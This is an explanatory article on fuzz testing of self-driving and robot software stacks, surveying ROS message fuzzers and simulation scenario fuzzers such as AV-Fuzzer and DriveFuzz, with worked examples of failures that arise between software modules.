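# Fuzzing autonomous vehicles and robots to find conflicts and failures between software modules

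## What a driving or robot stack is and what fuzzing does to it

Fuzzing tests software by using a program called a fuzzer to run it on many random or partly random inputs and check for failures. Security engineers have used fuzzing for more than three decades to find inputs that crash file readers, browsers and operating systems, and researchers now also apply it to the software of self-driving cars, drones and robots. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes fuzzing in simulation as a central technique for testing driving software, because dangerous encounters are expensive, rare and hard to reproduce on public roads.

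A file reader fails by crashing, but a car's software can fail while running without interruption, for example by driving the car into a barrier. Engineers may then find that every part did roughly what its developers intended, and that the fault was in how two parts worked together. Testing the parts one at a time tends to miss such faults.

### From a sensor reading to a movement

A stack is the complete software that turns sensor data into movement, and its modules are the parts that each do one job. Suppose a car is approaching a cyclist at 15 metres a second (54 km/h). Its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, delivers one scan, which is a cloud of points in space.

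Two modules use the lidar scan at the same time. Localisation matches the points to a stored map and combines the result with motion sensor readings to find the position, direction and speed of the ego vehicle, which is the vehicle the stack drives. Perception removes the ground points, groups the rest into objects and labels one of them a cyclist. A tracker then links that object to the cyclist in earlier scans to get the cyclist's speed, because an ordinary lidar scan records positions but not speeds.

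Prediction extends the track a few seconds into the future. Planning combines the predicted path with the map, the traffic lights and the ego vehicle's position to produce a trajectory, which is a list of positions for the car, each with a time and a speed. Control turns the trajectory into steering and acceleration. Autoware's *Node diagram* shows this sequence for one open-source stack, in which prediction is part of perception. In Apollo, another open-source stack, prediction is a separate module. Autoware sends the final command to the vehicle 33 times a second, according to its specification for that message, */control/command/control_cmd*.

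The modules normally communicate through named channels instead of calling one another directly. Each module publishes messages, such as a list of objects or a trajectory, on a channel, and any other module can subscribe to that channel. The software that carries the messages is called middleware. In ROS (Robot Operating System), the best-known example, the running programs are called nodes and the channels are called topics. Robots that don't drive on roads work the same way. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant robot in which one node publishes laser readings, another turns them into an estimate of the robot's position, and the motion planner reads that estimate along with the map and the obstacles.

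A module stores the messages that arrive and does its work when a clock ticks or when a message of a particular type comes in. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, write each such execution as a pair,

e = ⟨m_input, m_output⟩,

and a whole drive as five lists of these pairs, one each for perception, prediction, planning, control and localisation. The lists differ in length because the modules run at different rates. Apollo's modules usually run at least 10 times a second and some run 100 times, so the stack can produce more than 100 messages in a second, and a single planning message can hold over a thousand numbers. If planning runs at 10 hertz and control at 100, control issues ten commands on the strength of one trajectory, and the car in the example covers 1.5 metres before the next trajectory arrives. At any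 moment some module is working from slightly old data.

That is tolerable while the age of the data stays within known bounds. Autoware's *Architecture design* requires predictable delay and treats low delay as desirable but optional. Autoware also separates streams that need every message from real-time streams in which only the latest message matters, and a module that reads a real-time stream has to cope with missing messages.

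Five open-source systems appear repeatedly in the experiments. Apollo is the self-driving stack of the Chinese company Baidu, with its own middleware, Cyber RT. Autoware is a self-driving stack built on ROS 2, the current generation of ROS. openpilot, from comma.ai, is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes an ordinary car while the driver stays responsible. PX4 is flight-control software for drones. CARLA is a simulator that supplies the roads, traffic, weather and artificial sensor data needed to test a driving stack. These designs keep changing. Autoware 2.0 adds AI planning next to the older rule-based planning, but in release 2.0.0 the user picks one trajectory generator at launch, and the selector meant to compare candidate trajectories does not run yet.

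### The fuzzing loop

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace fuzzing to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a telephone line. Rain put stray characters on the line, which crashed standard UNIX programs. To cause such crashes deliberately, the three wrote a generator of random characters and used it to test 88 utility programs across seven versions of UNIX. They crashed or hung roughly a quarter to a third of the programs on each version that they tested at any length. Some thirty years later, Miller's group repeated the tests. Wilson (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, reports failures in 9 of 74 programs on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS, caused by much the same programming mistakes.

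An oracle is the rule testers use to tell a failure from a pass. Under Miller's crude oracle, a program failed only if it crashed or hung. According to the project's own page, UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, a program could respond senselessly to the input, or quietly exit, and still pass. This crudeness was a large advantage because the same oracle worked for every program and nobody had to work out the right output.

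Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, define fuzzing as the execution of a program on inputs from a space that "protrudes" beyond the inputs it expects. The inputs need not be pure noise. Many fuzzers start from a seed, usually a well-formed input, and apply mutations, which are random or guided changes to it. The best-known version of the resulting loop comes from Zalewski, in *american fuzzy lop*, a fuzzer from 2013. In outline:

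1. Take a seed from the queue and trim it to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged.
2. Mutate the seed many times and run the program on each mutant.
3. If a run takes the program through a step between two pieces of code that no earlier run took, add the mutant to the queue as a new seed.
4. If a run crashes or hangs, save the input for a human to examine.
5. Return to the queue.

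The measurement in step 3 is the feedback, which the fuzzer uses to choose what to alter next. The feedback is separate from the oracle, which determines whether a run failed, so a run that passes can still be worth keeping.

Fuzzers differ in how much information they use about a program's internals. Suppose a program malfunctions only when four bytes of its input equal one particular value. A black-box fuzzer uses only inputs and outputs, so it has to hit the value by luck, with a chance of about one in 4.3 billion per try. A white-box fuzzer analyses the code to find the condition and solve for the value, which is precise but slow on large programs. A grey-box fuzzer, such as Zalewski's, collects limited information, typically which branches of the code ran. If the program compares the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte causes a new branch to run, and the fuzzer keeps that input.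 It then needs about 256 tries per byte on average, or roughly a thousand in all, provided the mutations change the right byte.

Fuzzers can also create inputs from scratch instead of from seeds. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) calls this generation-based fuzzing, as distinct from mutation. Manès and colleagues concede that the boundaries between black-, grey- and white-box fuzzing are loose, and they are even looser in vehicle testing. A driving fuzzer can be black-box, using no information about the stack's code, and still get excellent feedback by reading the ground truth (the true position and speed of every object) from the simulator.

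### What has to change for a vehicle

Hu, Guo and colleagues at Baidu adapted the fuzzing loop to driving almost term by term in *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021). The seed becomes a scenario, a test input that specifies the road, the route, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. A mutation changes something in the scenario, such as another car's speed or the lighting. The run is a simulated drive, and a collision replaces the program crash.

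The analogy strains first at the oracle. An operating system notices when a program crashes. Someone has to define a violation, the run-level failure that a driving oracle reports, and write code to detect it. Wan and colleagues give the basic safety rule as a condition on every moment t and every object O:

dist(bbox(A, t), bbox(O, t)) ≥ c.

Here A is the ego vehicle, bbox is the box that encloses a vehicle or object, dist is the shortest distance between two boxes, and c is the smallest distance that counts as safe. A car that stays parked would satisfy this rule in many scenarios, so they add a second rule that the ego vehicle must end at its destination. A reckless driver can also hit an ego vehicle that did everything properly. Hu and colleagues therefore added software that judges fault, which can itself be wrong, and stored only the collisions it attributed to the ego vehicle.

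A stack also keeps state between inputs, whereas a simple file reader starts afresh with each one. Its behavior in the twentieth second of a drive depends on the tracks, estimates and plans from the previous nineteen. In a closed-loop simulation, where the stack's commands change what its sensors see next, its behavior also depends on where those commands have put the car. Wan and colleagues describe the first death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. The software detected the woman 5.2 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and the changes cleared the movement history that prediction should have used to work out her path. Exposing that loss would have required a test with a sequence of scans, since a single scan could have revealed only a wrong label.

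Modules also run in parallel at their own rates, so messages can arrive in a different order each time the same scenario is run. One run may end in a collision and another may not. Testers call such a test flaky.

Code coverage, the share of the program's code that tests have executed, is also a poor guide. A stack repeats the same loops many times a second, so an uneventful drive soon executes much of the code that any drive would, and coverage stops rising while most of the dangerous situations remain untried. Hu and colleagues argued that code coverage may lead a fuzzer to programming errors rather than to unsafe driving, and instead rewarded scenarios in which the car drove over stretches of road it had not driven before. The fuzzer in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) scores, among other things, how critical a scenario was and how varied the violations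 are. The choice of what to reward matters more than it would in fuzzing a file reader, because far fewer runs are possible. If a 30-second drive takes 30 seconds to simulate, one simulator completes at most 2,880 drives in a day.

Mutations also need more care. Putting random bytes in a scenario file would mostly produce files that the simulator rejects, and a pedestrian who appears from nowhere one metre ahead of the bumper reveals little about the stack. Scenario fuzzers therefore aim for situations that are unusual but possible. This fits the definition by Manès and colleagues only loosely, because the stack's developers expected it to handle many of the most informative scenarios.

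### Where a fuzzer can enter

A fuzzer can corrupt the bytes that reach a module, or it can keep the message well formed and change its contents or timing, for example by giving an object a negative speed or delivering a trajectory late. It can alter sensor data by adding noise to a camera image or supplying a false position from the satellite receiver. It can change settings, such as the gains of a drone's flight controller or the permitted braking force. It can also change the scenario without changing the software. If a robot takes spoken or written instructions, the fuzzer can reword them, make them ambiguous or ask for something unsafe.

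Feeding fuzzed inputs in close to a module makes tests quick and precise, but less realistic. A planner that fails when a message reports a cyclist moving at 900 metres a second has a bug, but the perception module may never send such a message. Scenario fuzzing avoids this problem because every message comes from the module that would send it on the road, although the sensor data is artificial. Its failures are harder to trace, because the whole stack takes part in the run and a collision alone does not identify the module, or pair of modules, that caused it.

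### What counts as a module conflict

Chur and colleagues observe that robot failures often come from interactions among software parts. Yet in their map of the robot-testing literature, they count 43 papers on testing in simulation and only seven on integration tests, which check how parts work together.

A module conflict is a failure that arises from how modules combine, so its explanation has to involve at least two modules and the connection between them. It can take four forms: the modules disagree, make different assumptions, compete for the controls or amplify each other's errors.

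A failure can occur when two modules disagree. Suppose a car is driving in the left of two lanes with a van on its right. Localisation correctly places the car in the left lane. Because of a worn lane marking, perception places the car in the right lane and the van on the hard shoulder. Planning takes the car's lane from localisation and the van's position from perception, so it treats the right lane as empty and steers the car into the van. If planning had used either module's positions for both vehicles, the car would have stayed where it was.

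*Mismatched assumptions.* Modules can conflict even when each works as its developers intended. For example, perception publishes the position of a stationary 12-metre truck's centre, but planning's developers assumed the published position was that of the rear end. Planning therefore sets the vehicle's stopping point 5 metres short of the centre, which is one metre inside the truck.

Two modules can issue competing commands. Suppose a branch lies in the road, and an avoidance function steers left around it while a route-following function steers right towards an exit. Either manoeuvre would clear the branch, but the software that chooses between them keeps switching, so the car goes straight towards it. Real stacks also have to choose between commands. Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate*, for example, receives several control commands and forwards one to the vehicle.

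One module can amplify another's error. Suppose the box that perception draws around a parked car shifts sideways by 10 centimetres between two scans, well within its permitted error. The scans are a tenth of a second apart, so prediction calculates that the car is moving sideways at one metre a second and will be three metres over, in the ego vehicle's lane, in three seconds. Planning brakes hard although the lane is clear, and the driver behind cannot stop in time.

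A module error is a wrong output of one module, whether or not a violation follows. If perception fails to report a pedestrian and the rest of the stack responds properly to the road as reported, the collision comes from a module error, not a module conflict, even though the mistake passed through several modules before it affected the brakes. Module errors and conflicts can occur together, as they do with the van, where perception has the lane wrong. Real cases can be hard to classify. In the fatal collision that Wan and colleagues describe, the wrong labels were module errors. They were so harmful because a new label erased the history on which prediction relied, which comes close to the amplified form of conflict. Wan and colleagues also point out that one cannot tell from the wrong prediction alone whether the fault began in prediction or in perception.

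Traffic engineers use the word "conflict" differently, to mean that two road users are on course to collide unless one of them reacts. If a cyclist swerves in front of the car and the stack brakes in time, that is a traffic conflict, but no module has failed. A module conflict can happen with no other road user present. For example, if one module registers that the car has reached a stop line and another does not, the car can remain stopped at an empty junction.

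## Experiments on robot nodes and message middleware

ROS nodes affect one another mainly through messages, so a fuzzer can test the connection between two modules by altering messages, without a road or traffic. When a test fails, the tester also has the message that triggered the failure.

### Altering a typed message

Every ROS topic has a message type, a fixed list of named fields, each with a data type. For instance, a speed command for a small wheeled robot holds a forward speed and a turning rate, both decimal numbers. ROS does not publish messages that do not fit their topic's type, so most random character strings like those that crashed UNIX programs in 1989 would never reach a node.

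*RoboFuzz* (Kim and Kim, 2022) starts the robot's software and maps its nodes, topics and message types. It then picks one field of a seed message, looks up its data type, and changes the value to another of the same type. Some of these operations, such as flipping a bit, come from Zalewski's fuzzer. Others insert values that programmers tend to forget, such as the largest number the type can hold, infinity, or NaN ("not a number"), which computers use for results like zero divided by zero. NaN is especially awkward because every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false, so a check that reduces the speed if it is above the limit does not catch it.

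The tester also chooses how many messages the fuzzer sends, how often it sends them, and how long to watch. A robot that drives to a given point needs one message and time to act on it, whereas a drone under remote control needs a steady stream of messages, of which the fuzzer alters one.

### Wrong behaviour without a crash

Kim and Kim tested ROS 2 Foxy, a 2020 release that is no longer supported, and four systems that run on it: a PX4 drone, the small wheeled robot TurtleBot3, the robot-arm library MoveIt 2, and Turtlesim, a tutorial program that moves a turtle around a screen. Checking only for crashes would have missed most of the bugs they were looking for, so they wrote oracles that check for correct behaviour.

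One set of oracles checks physical laws. A robot's position can't vanish or become NaN, and an arm can't move while all its joints have zero velocity. MoveIt 2 failed the second check by publishing zero joint velocities while the arm was moving. In Turtlesim, a large enough turning command made the turtle's direction and then its position NaN. Other oracles compare the robot's behaviour with its documentation and data sheets. For the drone and the TurtleBot3, Kim and Kim also sent the same messages to a real robot and a simulated copy and looked for differences.

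The TurtleBot3 produced a good example. Its documentation gives a top speed of 0.22 metres a second, and Kim and Kim commanded exactly that. The firmware, which is the software on the robot's control board, first calculated its own limit from the radius of the wheel (0.033 metres) and the speed of the motor (61 revolutions a minute):

0.033 × 2π × 61 / 60 = 0.2108 m/s.

It reduced the command to this speed and converted it into the motor's units, which gave 266.37. The firmware allows values up to 337, so it sent the command on. But the motor's documented limit is 265, and the motor ignored the command. The robot stood still although the user had asked for a permitted speed, and neither the motor nor the software reported an error. This is a conflict of mismatched assumptions, although one of the two parts is a motor rather than a software module.

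Kim and Kim found similar mismatches inside ROS. Its type system accepted the value 65,535 in an array of 8-bit integers, which can hold at most 127. It also silently turned −32 into 224 in an array that allows no negative numbers. Many developers trust the type system and leave range checks out of their nodes, so a bad value can pass from one module to another whose developers thought it impossible.

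Kim and Kim reported 30 bugs, 13 of them in the inner layers of ROS. They replayed the recorded messages for each bug, checked that the same oracle reported the same error, and counted no false positives. The absence of false positives means only that each behaviour broke a written rule, and sometimes the rule was wrong. Several of the PX4 bugs are wrong or inconsistent descriptions in the documentation, so the right fix may be to correct the documentation. Other bugs are more alarming. For example, PX4 accepted a horizontal acceleration of 3,000 metres per second squared, although the documented maximum is 5.

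Oracles like these take a lot of work to write. Kim and Kim needed about two weeks to study each system and write its rules, whereas a crash oracle works on almost any system. Behavioural faults also seem harder to repair. *RoboBugBench* (2026) collects 33 real ROS 2 defects and grades each proposed repair by compiling it and running the robot. Leading AI models repaired between 24.2% and 36.4% of the defects in one attempt. The success rate was 66.7% where the program only had to keep running, and 22.2% where the robot had to behave correctly.

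Code coverage gave RoboFuzz little guidance. On PX4 it reached 21% within ten minutes and hardly rose in the rest of a 12-hour run, although the drone kept behaving in new ways. Kim and Kim therefore added feedback from the robot's physical state. The drone's two motion sensors should agree but tend to diverge during violent movements, so the fuzzer favours messages that make them disagree more. It also favours messages that increase the error in the drone's estimate of its position. The fuzzer triggered one PX4 bug nine times in 12 hours with this feedback and twice without it. This suggests that the feedback steers the drone towards failures, but doesn't show that it uncovers more kinds of bug.

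### The order and timing of callbacks

A ROS node does most of its work in callbacks, functions that run when a message arrives. The ROS executor chooses which waiting callback runs next and can run several at once. Their order can change from run to run.

The order in which callbacks run can matter even if every value is right. Suppose a robot is turning at 90 degrees a second and one of its nodes combines laser scans with position estimates. If the callback for a new scan runs before the callback for the matching estimate, the node may combine the scan with an estimate that is a tenth of a second old. The robot has turned nine degrees in that time, so the node misplaces an obstacle five metres away by almost 80 centimetres. A careful programmer compares the timestamps of the two messages, but a fuzzer that changes only values won't reveal whether the node makes this check.

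*ROZZ* (Xie, Bai and colleagues) puts an extra node between each sensor and the nodes that read it. This node drops, duplicates or reorders messages. ROZZ also alters user commands, configuration files and a few values in the sensor messages. It uses branch coverage across all the nodes as feedback, and its oracle is AddressSanitizer, which reports illegal uses of memory.

Xie and colleagues ran ten navigation, localisation and mapping programs on a simulated TurtleBot3, again under Foxy, for 24 hours each. They found 43 bugs, while the programs' own test suites and benchmarks found none in the same time. Developers confirmed and fixed 20 of the bugs, and seven of those 20 came from callbacks that ran at the same time as other code.

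One of the seven was in the planner of Nav2, the standard navigation software for ROS 2. The planner stores the robot's footprint, its outline on the ground. When a message with a new footprint arrives, a callback replaces the stored footprint and frees the old one's memory. If another function is reading the old footprint at that moment, it can end up reading freed memory. An ordinary message can trigger this error, depending on when it arrives. Both functions belong to the planner, so the error is inside one module rather than a conflict between modules.

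ROZZ found 23 bugs in five Nav2 programs, while a simpler tool that altered sensor values and dropped messages at random found nine. Unlike the simpler tool, ROZZ also changed the order of messages, altered settings and used feedback. Xie and colleagues did not test these three additions separately, so it is hard to say how much changing the message order helped.

*Enhancing ROS System Fuzzing through Callback Tracing* (2024) introduced R2D2, a fuzzer that uses callback timing as its feedback. According to Park and Oh's *Comparative Analysis and Trends in ROS Fuzzing* (2025), R2D2 records when each callback starts and ends and when messages leave and arrive. It considers the system to be in a new state if callbacks run in a new order, one takes unusually long, or the flow of messages drops sharply. It then prioritizes mutating the inputs that led to new states. Branch coverage would not distinguish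 between two runs that execute the same lines of code in a different order, even if the robot moves differently.

Researchers tested R2D2 on Nav2, TurtleBot3, Turtlesim and Autoware, making it one of the few ROS message fuzzers also applied to a driving stack. Its tracing slows execution by a modest 10.4% on average, but slowing callbacks can change which one finishes first, so some timing bugs may appear or disappear. Park and Oh add that R2D2 cannot judge whether a movement breaks a physical limit or a rule of the task.

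*Multi-Dimensional and Message-Guided Fuzzing for Robotic Programs* (2024) describes ROFER, a fuzzer that learns which kinds of input are worth altering. Park and Oh report that 49 of the 88 bugs it found appeared only when it altered two or more kinds of input together, such as a setting and a sensor message. ROFER found 45 more bugs than ROZZ but covered only 3% more branches, which is another reason to distrust coverage as a measure of progress.

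Nodes are especially prone to failure while they shut down. Messages can still arrive after a node has started destroying its objects, and a callback may then try to use one that no longer exists. GoesM's *ROCF* lists 32 such bugs in Nav2 and the mapping package slam_toolbox. The node was deactivating, cleaning up or shutting down in 30 of them, and still configuring itself in the other two.

| Fuzzer | Source | Feedback | Failures it detects | Bugs reported | Outcome |
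|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFuzz | Kim and Kim | Robot's physical state, code coverage | Broken physical laws and specifications, some software errors | 30 | 25 acknowledged, 6 fixed |
| ROZZ | Xie and colleagues | Branch coverage in every node | Memory errors, uncaught exceptions | 43 | 20 confirmed and fixed |
| R2D2 | *Enhancing ROS System Fuzzing through Callback Tracing* | Order and timing of callbacks | Software faults, especially in timing | 39 | 6 fixed |
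| ROFER | *Multi-Dimensional and Message-Guided Fuzzing for Robotic Programs* | Features of the messages | Memory errors, exceptions | 88 | 46 confirmed |
| ROCF | GoesM | Code coverage | Memory errors from concurrent callbacks | 32 | 19 have numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws |

The totals are a poor guide to which fuzzer is best, because a "bug" means something different in each row. RoboFuzz's total includes errors in documentation. ROCF's 32 entries point to only 26 different lines of code, because several programs share the same faulty code.

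Some callback mistakes can be detected without running the robot. *ROSCallBaX*, by Kate, Gao and colleagues, analyses source code to look for inconsistencies in how developers set up callbacks.

### Comparing versions and fuzzing state machines

Differential fuzzing avoids much of the work of writing oracles. The tester gives the same input to two programs that ought to agree and investigates any difference in their outputs. Chur and colleagues describe RROSFuzz, which applies this method to different versions of a ROS package. Suppose the old version of a planner finds a way round a wall, but the new version, given the same map and destination, reports that no path exists. The tester can detect this change without knowing the best path.

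A difference between the two versions does not show which is right, and it may be an intended improvement. The comparison also misses errors that both versions share. Callback timing can make one version produce different outputs from the same messages, so a tester would have to run the old version several times to learn how much it varies on its own. Kim and Kim used a related comparison inside ROS, whose C++ and Python libraries should call the same underlying functions with the same results.

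Many robots also have a program that decides what to do next, often written as a state machine. Each state does one step of a task, such as finding a person, and passes data to the next. In *Fuzz Testing in Behavior-Based Robotics*, Delgado, Campusano and Bergel tested state machines written in SMACH, a Python framework for the first generation of ROS. Purely random data would only have produced trivial type errors, so they used a grammar, a set of rules for building well-formed inputs. Python code seldom declares the types of data it expects, so they recorded the data that states exchanged during normal runs and inferred the types from it.

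Delgado and colleagues fuzzed software from a University of Chile team that enters a humanoid Pepper robot in the RoboCup competition. They ran each of the software's 124 states by itself 100 times, and the fuzzer exposed six errors. To show how such errors arise, they describe a state that used to pass on a pair of coordinates but, after an update, passed on the name of a place. The next state still took the first two items as coordinates, so it read "Door" as the position ("D", "o"). In another example, a speech module wrote "Yes" while the next state checked for "yes", so the robot aborted the task when its user agreed. Both are small-scale conflicts between modules, because each side makes sense on its own.

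Seven team members reviewed the errors and rated them important (4 to 5 out of 5) but not very hard to find (1.7 to 3 out of 5). Most of the members had seen the errors before. The team had even fixed one for the 2018 competition but never added the fix to the main software. Because the fuzzer tests each state alone, it may supply data that the previous state would never send. The tester then has to correct the grammar and start again.

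### DDS and the effects of a crashed node

ROS 2 runs on DDS (Data Distribution Service), middleware that lets nodes find one another, serializes their messages and carries them across the network. Several vendors supply their own versions. A fuzzer at this level alters the bytes of network packets, including parts that never reach ROS programs. ROS's type rules offer little protection here, because DDS has to parse a packet before ROS can check the message.

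RoboFuzz sends only correctly formatted messages, so it does not test the DDS middleware. Kim and Kim warn that a flaw in this layer could let a malformed message crash an entire system. Mayoral-Vilches (2022), in *RHM 0.4*, a robot security manual, lists two flaws that fuzzing exposed in OpenDDS, an implementation of DDS. Both affect releases before 3.18.1, and one can crash ROS 2 nodes. Two flaws in one product are a small sample, but a DDS flaw can affect nodes as different as a camera and a planner, since both may rely on the same library.

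When a node crashes, the nodes that read its topics stop receiving messages from it but don't necessarily get an error. What happens next depends on how each node uses the last message it received. If localisation crashes while a robot is moving at one metre a second, a planner that keeps using the last position will be three metres out after three seconds. If control crashes, the wheels may hold their last commanded speed, unless the motor electronics stop them after a period without commands. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which a request to cancel a task crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving even after it had hit an obstacle.

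The crash is a module error. It becomes a module conflict if the developers of another node assumed that the messages would never stop.

### Whether a robot would receive such a message

A developer who gets one of these bug reports can usually send the same input again and see the same code fail. Xie and colleagues could reproduce all 43 of their bugs this way. Replay proves that the defect exists, but the input may be unrealistic, such as a command for a drone to accelerate at 3,000 metres per second squared.

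Xie and colleagues tried to stay closer to real conditions by recording sensor messages during a normal run and altering only a few values, because sensors work properly most of the time. However, their sensors were simulated, and simulators have bugs too. Ren, Li and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Fuzz Testing for the Gazebo Robotic Simulator*, fuzzed Gazebo, the simulator used in most of the RoboFuzz and ROZZ experiments, and found 25 distinct crashes in less than six months. Gazebo's developers fixed or confirmed 24 of them.

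The callback bugs seem more realistic, because many of them need only an ordinary message that arrives at a bad moment, and robots exchange messages constantly. It is unclear how often messages arrive at such moments.

Strange values sometimes occur outside the laboratory. *Breaking Bots*, a 2023 talk from the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the center has tested dozens of government and commercial systems since 2011 and found bugs in more than 30. In one case, a test value made a robot collide with its own body. Months later, the same failure happened on a physical robot and damaged it beyond repair. NREC did almost all of this work under restricted funding, so outsiders can't tell how many of its other test values reached a working robot.

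## Experiments on whole driving stacks in simulation

Scenario fuzzing avoids the unrealistic messages that a message fuzzer can produce, but each drive takes minutes, so a fuzzer may run only a few hundred scenarios a day on one simulator. Most of the research is therefore about choosing the next scenario well.

### Stopping distance as a guide

Li, Li and colleagues, in *AV-FUZZER*, describe a fuzzer that many later researchers have used for comparison. AV-Fuzzer keeps the road and the weather fixed and changes only how the vehicles around the ego vehicle drive. Its score for any moment of a drive is

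δ = d_safe − d_stop.

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel before it hits something, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a). At 15 metres per second, with braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres. With a 25-metre gap ahead, δ is +6.25 metres and the car can stop in time. With a 15-metre gap, δ is −3.75 metres, so the car can't stop before the point where the obstacle is now.

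A negative score doesn't always lead to a crash, because the vehicle ahead may pull away. But the score lets the fuzzer choose between two drives that both passed. AV-Fuzzer uses the lowest δ in a drive as the scenario's score and searches for scenarios that lower it.

The fuzzer searches for dangerous scenarios with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on evolution. It keeps a small population of scenarios, each listing the other vehicles' speeds and lane changes over time. Mutation replaces one manoeuvre with another, and crossover swaps a vehicle between two scenarios. The more dangerous a scenario is, the more likely it is to survive into the next generation. For example, if a van overtakes the ego vehicle and cuts in, a mutation that makes the van slow down afterwards shrinks the gap, so the fuzzer will probably keep that version and mutate it again.

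When AV-Fuzzer finds a near miss, it searches close variants for a few generations at twice the usual mutation rate. If the scores stop improving, it generates 1,000 random scenarios and restarts from the ones least similar to those it has already tried.

Li and colleagues tested Apollo 3.5, an early version, for ten hours on a motorway and ten on a city road. Each drive took 3.6 minutes on average, so they could run only about 330. The fuzzer found 13 violations, compared with five for a method based on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and one for random manoeuvres in the same time.

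In one of the crashes, Apollo was following a car that hit a stationary vehicle and stopped abruptly. Apollo began to brake 7.3 metres away, at 41 km/h, but needed at least 8.75 metres to stop, so δ was −1.45 metres. In another, Apollo mistook two cars side by side for a single car in the next lane and drove into the one ahead of it.

Li and colleagues sorted the 13 crashes into five types by the vehicles' paths and the likely weakness in Apollo. Another 180 hours of searching produced 46 more crashes, all of the same five types, which the team took as a sign that the search was saturated. It could also mean that a search that always rewards small gaps keeps finding the same few crashes. Experiments from 2026, described below, favour the second explanation.

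### How DriveFuzz scores a drive

*Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) presents DriveFuzz, which changes much more of the scenario. A seed is a route on an empty road in sunny weather, and the stack must first complete it without a violation. In each cycle, the fuzzer adds one vehicle, pedestrian or puddle, then makes and runs a batch of mutants that alter the new item or the weather. If no mutant causes a violation, the next cycle starts from the one in which the stack drove worst, so road users and puddles accumulate. After a set number of cycles without a violation, the fuzzer moves on to another seed.

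The added vehicles and pedestrians can obey the traffic rules, carry out a fixed series of manoeuvres, travel in a straight line regardless of everyone else, or stand still. A puddle is an invisible patch of low friction, which can also represent black ice. The fuzzer also varies weather settings such as rain, fog and the height of the sun.

Physical constraints keep the scenarios believable. Everything must be in place before the drive starts, and road users must begin at least a few metres apart and may not overlap buildings. The fuzzer also caps their speeds, for example at 20 mph (32 km/h) for vehicles and 6 mph (10 km/h) for pedestrians. A pedestrian can't wait at the kerb and then jump in front of the car. These limits prevent many unfair tests, but they also rule out some real dangers, such as a car crossing a junction at 60 km/h.

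DriveFuzz has three oracles:

- The collision oracle reports any contact between the ego vehicle and another object.
- The infraction oracle reports speeding, leaving the lane and running a red light.
- The immobility oracle reports a car that stands still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason, such as a traffic light.

To check the oracles, Kim and colleagues deliberately caused 500 violations. The oracles detected 496 and missed four lane violations because of a known fault in one of CARLA's sensors.

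For drives that pass, the fuzzer calculates a driving-quality score:

score = −(ha + hb + ht + os + us + c/md).

The first three terms count the simulation frames with hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turns. The next two count frames with oversteer, where the car turns more than the steering angle should produce, and understeer, where it turns less. md is the smallest distance to any other road user, and c is a weight that the tester chooses. Acceleration or braking counts as hard at 0.6 times the acceleration of gravity (about 5.9 metres per second squared) or more, so the braking in the earlier example is just hard enough to count.

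Suppose c is 10 and the fuzzer has just added a puddle to a scenario with one parked van. The first mutant puts the puddle on a straight stretch near the van. The car brakes hard for four frames and passes two metres from the van, so its score is −(4 + 10/2) = −9. The second mutant puts the puddle on a bend. The car turns hard for three frames, oversteers for eight, and comes no closer than ten metres to the van, so its score is −(3 + 8 + 10/10) = −12. DriveFuzz keeps the second mutant because its score is lower, whereas a fuzzer that scored only distance would have kept the first.

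To test whether this feedback helped, Kim and colleagues fuzzed Autoware for six hours from one seed, three times with the score and three times without. The fuzzer caused an average of 19 violations with the score and 10 without it, but those 19 violations came from only three bugs.

### The bugs DriveFuzz found

In about a week of fuzzing, Kim and colleagues found 33 new bugs: 17 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent (a simpler driving program that comes with CARLA), and three in CARLA itself. Developers had confirmed ten of the 33 by the time the paper appeared. The Autoware results are for versions from 2022 or earlier.

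| Layer | Autoware | Behavior Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 1 | 0 |
| Perception, including localisation | 6 | 2 |
| Planning | 8 | 9 |
| Control | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 13 |

Most of these bugs are logic errors. Behavior Agent treated stop signs as red lights and waited indefinitely for a green light. At the bottom of a steep slope, Autoware mistook the flat road ahead for a huge obstacle and did not move. Six of the bugs are missing features. For example, neither program tried to move out of the way of a vehicle approaching from the side or from behind, although Autoware's lidar could detect it.

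The table assigns each bug to one layer, so it doesn't show which bugs involve two. Bug 15, for instance, is listed under planning but also involves perception. A car running Autoware turns at a junction that a stationary vehicle partly blocks, and the edge of its bumper hits the vehicle. Perception ignores the car's size and measures the distance to the obstacle from the car's centre. Planning then uses that distance to check whether the path is clear, also without allowing for the car's size.

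Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide and its centre will pass 70 centimetres from the obstacle. A single point would get past, but the car's side is 90 centimetres from its centre, so the car hits the obstacle. Either module could have prevented the collision by allowing for the car's size. A test of perception alone would probably have missed the problem, since a distance from the car's centre is a good measurement if the next module treats it as one. This fits the mismatched form of module conflict, though one could also say that both modules made the same omission. Bug 15 is also easy to miss in a drive. In one set of tests, the car hit the obstacle only when the obstacle was between 14.6 and 15.26 metres from the car's starting position, a range of 66 centimetres.

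Bug 17 involves control and perception. Autoware's controller steers towards a point ahead on the planned path instead of following every point along it, which makes the drive smoother. The default minimum distance to that point was too long, so on a sharp right turn at low speed, the car cut the corner and drove over the kerb. Perception then failed to identify the fences and street lights on this unexpected path, and the car hit them.

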